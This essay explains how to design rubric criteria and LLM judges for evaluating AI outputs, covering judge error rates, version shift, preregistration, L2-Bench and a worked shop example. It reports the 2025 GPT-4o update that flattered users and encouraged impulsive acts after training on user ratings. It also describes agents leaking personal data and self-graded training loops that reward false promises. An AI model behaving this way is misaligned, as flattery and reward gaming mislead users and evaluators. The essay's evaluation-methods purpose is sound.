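Good criteria are of little use if the judge can't apply them. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) checked whether the judge could apply each criterion separately. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. Its 129 criteria follow conventions that finance professionals largely share. For example, one clearly labeled date should control the whole timeline, so that an analyst can postpone a deal by changing a single cell.

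Fixed rules grade 20 of the criteria and GPT-5.6 Sol grades the other 109. To test the model, the team prepared two versions of a correct spreadsheet for each criterion it grades, one that clearly met the criterion and one with a violation inserted by an expert. The model graded all 218 spreadsheets three times. In a second test, experts graded 12 spreadsheets that agents had built, and the team compared their verdicts with the model's.

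| | Prepared pairs | Agents' spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts compared | 654 | 1,152 |
| Judge was right | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| False alarms | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Missed violations | 3.4% | 11.1% |

The judge missed about one in nine real violations, three times the rate on the prepared pairs. The experts had inserted unambiguous faults into those pairs, and agents' mistakes are often less clear. The pairs also can't show whether one fault lowers the judge's grades on other criteria, as happens when a judge fails to separate the criteria.

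If the judge's errors are independent, a perfect spreadsheet checked against 109 criteria would get about two false alarms on average, and only 13% of perfect spreadsheets would get none. Poeltl and colleagues therefore allow a few violations at each level of importance, which lets a perfect spreadsheet pass about 95% of the time. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, still passed only 16% of the tasks, and the true pass rate is probably lower because the judge misses some faults.

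The team could test each criterion because all the tasks draw on the same list. Checking HealthBench's judge as thoroughly would require a good and a faulty reply for each of its 48,562 criteria.

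## How discovered criteria fail and what fixed criteria protect

If the shop rewrites its criteria every month, it will catch new faults quickly but lose track of whether its descriptions are improving. Evaluators who derive their criteria from outputs and feedback also risk missing harms that nobody reports, rewarding flattery and favoring a model they already like. Fixed criteria protect against much of this, though they have some of the same problems.

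### Comparing scores over time

Suppose the shop's old model scored 0.72 on the first version of its criteria. The shop then decides that descriptions may mention a product's weaknesses and drops the penalty for repeating complaints. A new model scores 0.78 on the revised list. That looks like progress, but both the model and the list have changed. If the shop kept the old model's descriptions, it can grade them again:

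| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| New model | not scored | 0.78 |

On the same criteria, the new model is three points worse.

Regrading is much harder for a public leaderboard with hundreds of models, including some that developers have withdrawn. Maintainers usually freeze a numbered version of the criteria, check it on held-out outputs and use it to grade every model until the next version.

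The evaluator also has to keep the version of the LLM judge fixed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave an older and a newer version of each of three open models the same rubric and the same research proposals, then compared which proposals each version placed in the top 30%. The selection changed by 37% when Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5, by 39% between two versions of Gemma and by 59% between two versions of Mistral Small. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each one.

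Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new judge on about 200 gradings before switching to it. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it. If it changes the order of the proposals more than repeated runs of one version do, the evaluator should regrade the old outputs. If it is only stricter or more lenient throughout, adjusting the scale is enough. The check gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of judges, which is limited evidence. The check can also mislead if the test proposals are unusual. Gemma's new version was clearly stricter on the proposals chosen for the check, but not on the wider set.

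### Harms that users don't notice

A person who asks a model for a program can see whether it runs, but usually not whether it is secure. For example, a program that unpacks uploaded files may handle ordinary ones correctly and still let an attacker's file overwrite others on the server.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents 450 coding tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions describe what the software should do but don't mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the program works and whether a real attack on it succeeds. Six leading models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of tasks with code that was both working and secure, at only 25.1%. These figures imply that at least about two thirds of each model's working solutions failed the security tests.

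The team favored complicated cases and selected code in which programmers had already made a security mistake, so insecure code is probably less common in everyday work. But users are unlikely to report such flaws. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviewed 101 online sources about people who build software by describing it to a model. It found that many skipped testing, trusted the code uncritically or left the checking to the AI, so a thumbs-up from them means little more than that the program ran.

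People also overlook leaked information. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) studied agents that handle personal tasks such as answering email. Participants drafted a reply and compared it with the agent's. Some preferred the agent's reply or considered both good, even when the agent's revealed more, and the rate of harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% to 55.0%. The people giving feedback may also not be the ones whose information leaks.

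Unequal treatment is harder still to notice from a single output. A manager who asks a model to assess one job application can't see that the same application would have scored lower under another name. HELM's fairness test can reveal this difference because it makes changes of this kind.

Asking users about safety directly may still reveal little. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two anonymous models at once and compare them. Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when asked to pick an overall winner. The models may often have been equally safe, but an ordinary conversation also gives people few chances to notice a difference in safety.

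Evaluators can supplement discovered criteria with criteria from experts and the law. The security benchmark, for example, covers 21 of the 25 weaknesses on a public list of the most dangerous software flaws, and the shop's lawyer could add rules on misleading advertising and personal data. This works, but it means that some criteria have to be fixed beforehand. An expert may discover a security hole by reading code a model wrote, but only if someone has already decided that security matters and asked the expert to look.

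### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

A change in training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI uses a mixture of reward signals in reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said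 it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

User feedback also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and the company's standard evaluations generally looked good, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reaction, and later called this "the wrong call".

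OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company reported no experimental results isolating the effect of the ratings. The episode is therefore good evidence that users can approve of a harmful change, but weaker evidence that their ratings caused the change.

A written criterion hadn't prevented the problem either. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it. Testers who talked to the model noticed something wrong, though they had no specific checklist item for it. OpenAI then in effect turned their observation into a fixed criterion when it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch.

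Users' reactions can still supply useful criteria if the evaluator waits long enough. For example, promising that children will never fear the dark again may sell more lanterns this week but lead more customers to return them next month.

### Users, experts and minorities

Experts and users can disagree sharply about the same answers. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested chatbot advice for people whose partners or former partners use phones, accounts or tracking devices to control them. The researchers, two of whom had formal training in supporting survivors, rated 268 answers from four chatbots and found 86% inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way. Many answers did not warn that an abuser might notice a changed setting and become more dangerous.

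In a separate survey, 114 survivors rated how confident they would feel following the advice. Most were at least somewhat confident. Aimee, a chatbot built for abuse survivors, got the highest average rating, though its lead over GPT and Claude was not statistically significant. The experts had rated 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the highest share of the four. Survivors rated the answers that the experts considered perfect no higher than the rest, but there were only 22 such answers.

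It still makes sense to let users set the criteria for practicality while experts set those for safety, and to report the two separately. One survivor pointed out that getting a separate phone plan would be difficult while a spouse paid the bills, and could start an argument. Problems like this are why the researchers had left survivors to judge whether people could act on the advice.

An LLM judge may favor lay users' preferences over experts'. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that a judge agreed with lay users 80% of the time in both dietetics and mental health, and with experts less often. Telling the judge to act as an expert improved its agreement with experts but lowered its agreement with lay users to 76%. A company that uses the default judge may favor its lay users' preferences without having decided to.

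Users also disagree with one another. In Petrova and colleagues' study of 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The differences were smaller for political groups (1.5 places) and ethnic groups (1.3). Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Participants chose their own topics, so the age groups may have differed in what they asked for as well as in the standards they judged by.

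Pooling everyone's votes can hide these differences. Suppose 800 of the shop's customers prefer descriptions with a joke, and 200 who are reading in a second language prefer descriptions without one because they find the jokes confusing. The pooled votes favor jokes by four to one, and a tool that derives criteria from those votes will reward jokes for everybody.

The shop could report results for each group, but that requires enough people in each. Petrova and colleagues collected at least 1,848 comparisons for each of their 22 groups. A shop won't get that many from its blind customers, for example. If descriptions have to work with software that reads text aloud, the shop should make this a fixed requirement instead of waiting for enough customers to prefer it.

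### Choosing criteria after seeing the results

An evaluator who has seen how two models perform can choose criteria that make either one look better. Scientists face the same problem with hypotheses. If a researcher measures 20 outcomes in a drug trial and reports only the one that improved, the result may be a coincidence. The usual safeguard is preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before collecting the data.

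The risk is easy to calculate. Suppose two models are equally good, and a statistical test on any one criterion has a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring the evaluator's favorite better. With 20 unrelated criteria, the chance that it wins on at least one is

1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40%

Related criteria would lower that chance. Testing the winning criterion on held-out outputs would usually expose a lucky result, because the same result would have to occur again.

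Held-out data does not stop an evaluator from picking criteria that favor one model when the models differ on those criteria. Suppose one model writes funnier descriptions and the other makes fewer mistakes. An evaluator who prefers the first can add a criterion for humor after reading the results, and that model will win on new outputs too. The humor scores are accurate, even though the evaluator chose the criterion to make that model win.

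The choice of judge settings can also affect the results. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that most judges' ratings were close to human ratings on average. But changing the rating scale could shift a judge's measured bias by up to 0.93 points on a task scored from 1 to 7. In a task of classifying answers as accurate or not, switching to another model changed the judge's leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points.

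Yorke (2026) showed in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that such choices can change the winner. GPT-4.1 compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts, judging the same answers under eight sets of instructions. A score above 50 means that GPT-4.1 mini did better. It scored about 53 to 54 under the four sets that had the judge explain its reasoning first, and just under 50 under the four that asked only for a verdict. An evaluator who chose the instructions after seeing the results could have declared either model the winner, although o3-mini's lead would have been tiny.

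Changing the criteria to put accuracy first moved the total by only half a point. The outcome changed on 26.9% of the prompts, but it also changed on 21.2% when Yorke reran the original setup. Yorke recommends choosing a few reasonable setups in advance, running each twice and reporting all the results.

Stating the criteria in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing them to fit the results, but someone who already knows the models' strengths can still write criteria that favor certain models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers who use language models to label data should publish their method and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which they couldn't have tried beforehand. Evaluators could similarly fix their criteria and then apply them to models released later.

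Evaluators can discover criteria and still fix them before comparing models. The shop's editor can read descriptions without knowing which model wrote them, settle the list of criteria and only then see the scores. This prevents deliberate favoritism unless she recognizes a model by its style.

### When one model writes the criteria and grades by them

A developer can use one model to write the criteria and grade its own answers by them, then train it on the grades. Suppose the criteria reward vivid product descriptions. Training makes the model's next descriptions more vivid, and the scores rise each time. But if no criterion penalizes false promises, nothing in the process will correct them.

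Letting the model read outputs before it writes the criteria doesn't solve this. Szymanski and colleagues warn that it may reinforce errors in those outputs.

An evaluator can break the loop by using evidence from outside the model at any of the three steps. Human criteria would probably help most, given how much they improved the judges' choices on RubricBench. A judge from another company also helps, but less if both models overlook the same faults. For some tasks, the evaluator can check the result without relying on a model's judgment.

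Wu and colleagues used Qwen3.8-Max to help write the tests for their security benchmark, then included it among the six models tested. Five security experts worked on the tests, and the grade depends on whether an attack succeeds against the running program. Both checks limit any advantage Qwen could gain from helping to write the tests, and it ranked in the middle of the six. A model that wrote a rubric for engaging prose and then graded its own work by it would have neither check.

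### L2-Bench's three layers

L2-Bench, from Oxford University Press, combines fixed and discovered criteria. It has 1,000 tasks in teaching English as a second language, such as planning a lesson or giving feedback on an essay. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *L2-Bench*, sort its criteria into three layers:

- **Universal criteria** cover the whole benchmark. There are nine, including suitability for the learner's age and protection of personal data, and their weights depend on the context. Suitability for age counts 10 points for young children but 2 for adults.
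- **Consensus criteria** cover every task that needs a particular skill. For example, feedback on a learner's work should mention at least one strength.
- **Task-specific criteria** cover what a single task requires, such as using the article about AI and music that a teacher supplied.

In one task, a learner who reads and writes English well asks why speaking it causes panic. The rubric contains these criteria:

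| Layer | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Language suits the learner's level | 9 |
| Universal | Ignores cultural sensitivities | −10 |
| Consensus | Shows understanding and empathy | 7 |
| Consensus | Raises the learner's belief in their own ability | 5 |
| Consensus | Helps the learner manage their own learning | 4 |
| Task-specific | Explains why speaking causes anxiety | 8 |
| Task-specific | Offers ways to manage it | 7 |

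The positive points add up to 40. An answer that does everything except help the learner manage their own learning scores 36/40 = 0.90. If it is also culturally insensitive, it scores 26/40 = 0.65.

The L2-Bench team settled the first two layers before writing the task-specific criteria, to limit criteria drift while authors prepared reference answers. The team hadn't known at the outset that it would need these layers. It largely discovered them as it compared professional teaching frameworks, wrote trial tasks and found that it couldn't score varied answers consistently without them.

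In a validation study, 221 teachers and other practitioners from 45 countries rated the adequacy of the criteria at 4.18 out of 5 on average. But human graders judged that the benchmark's own reference answers met only 80.9% of the relevant criteria, so either some of those answers are flawed or some of the criteria are unclear.

Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that penalties barely affect the total score. If 2% of answers to the question about speaking anxiety lost 10 of the 40 points for cultural insensitivity, the average would fall by only half a percentage point. All nine models they tested broke some universal criteria. A benchmark should report these violations separately, since a school may care more about them than about a small difference in the average.

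L2-Bench is also partly circular. Language models drafted the tasks, the task-specific criteria and the reference answers, which experts then revised and approved. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the top-ranked model is Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 85.5% against 84.1% for GPT 5.4. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion using a reference answer, which leaves less room for bias than an overall grade would. But the lead is only 1.4 points, and bias toward a model from the judge's own family could account for it.

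The team publishes numbered versions of L2-Bench to allow comparisons over time. It also keeps a similar set of tasks private to check whether models have memorized the public ones.

### What evaluators should write down

To check a combined design, other people need to know which criteria came first and what changed. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge, divided among five cards on the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final setup and the evaluation of the judge.

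To address the problems with discovered criteria, evaluators should record how they selected and validated the criteria, what the criteria miss and whose values they reflect. They should also say whether they changed the criteria after tuning the judge, and why they stopped. If the evaluation will continue, they should explain how they plan to maintain or retire it.

Chehbouni and colleagues recommend taking criteria from earlier expert work where possible rather than inventing new ones. They also recommend a small trial with both random and difficult examples, and accept that evaluators may revise the criteria as a result. If evaluators answer honestly, the cards make it easier to spot when someone has chosen a favorable list of criteria, but they don't prevent it. The team hasn't tested whether filling in the cards improves evaluations.

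### A procedure that combines both

The shop could combine fixed and discovered criteria in the following steps, which draw on the designs and safeguards above. None of these teams has tested the full sequence.

The shop first writes a short list of fixed criteria, before reading any descriptions: facts must match the product sheet, no customer's personal details may appear, and every claim must comply with advertising law. It can't expect customers' ratings to reveal these requirements. It sets a minimum for each.

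The shop then adds the discovered layer. It collects 300 descriptions from several models, removes the models' names and sets 150 aside at random. The editor reads the other 150, along with customers' comments, and adds her penalty for turning one remark into a promise. She should also ask people with different concerns. Lay users in the study by Szymanski and colleagues, for example, wanted suggestions they could afford. A language model can suggest more criteria, but a person decides which to keep.

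The shop then freezes version 1, which includes the wording of each criterion, the weights, the minimums, and the judge's exact version and instructions. It saves version 1 with a date before calculating any model's score.

The 150 descriptions set aside now serve as a test. The editor grades them herself and compares her verdicts with the judge's, criterion by criterion. She also looks for serious faults that the list doesn't cover. If she finds none, the shop can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of similar descriptions contain one, because a fault that occurred in 2% of them would appear at least once in

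1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 95%

of such samples. This assumes that she would recognize the fault, so someone with legal or technical knowledge should read the descriptions too. If the test leads the shop to change the list, it needs new descriptions for the next test.

Finally, the shop schedules revisions, perhaps every six months, and also reviews the list whenever it changes models. It reads a fresh sample, checks returns and complaints, and publishes version 2 with a list of changes. It grades the stored descriptions on the new version so it can compare old and new models fairly. If the judge must also change, the shop first runs both judges on the same descriptions.

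The shop shouldn't wait for the next scheduled revision to act on a dangerous fault. If descriptions start to recommend the lantern for use near petrol, the shop should block those descriptions the same day and record the new rule. It can keep reporting version 1 scores until the revision, with a note that they don't cover this fault.
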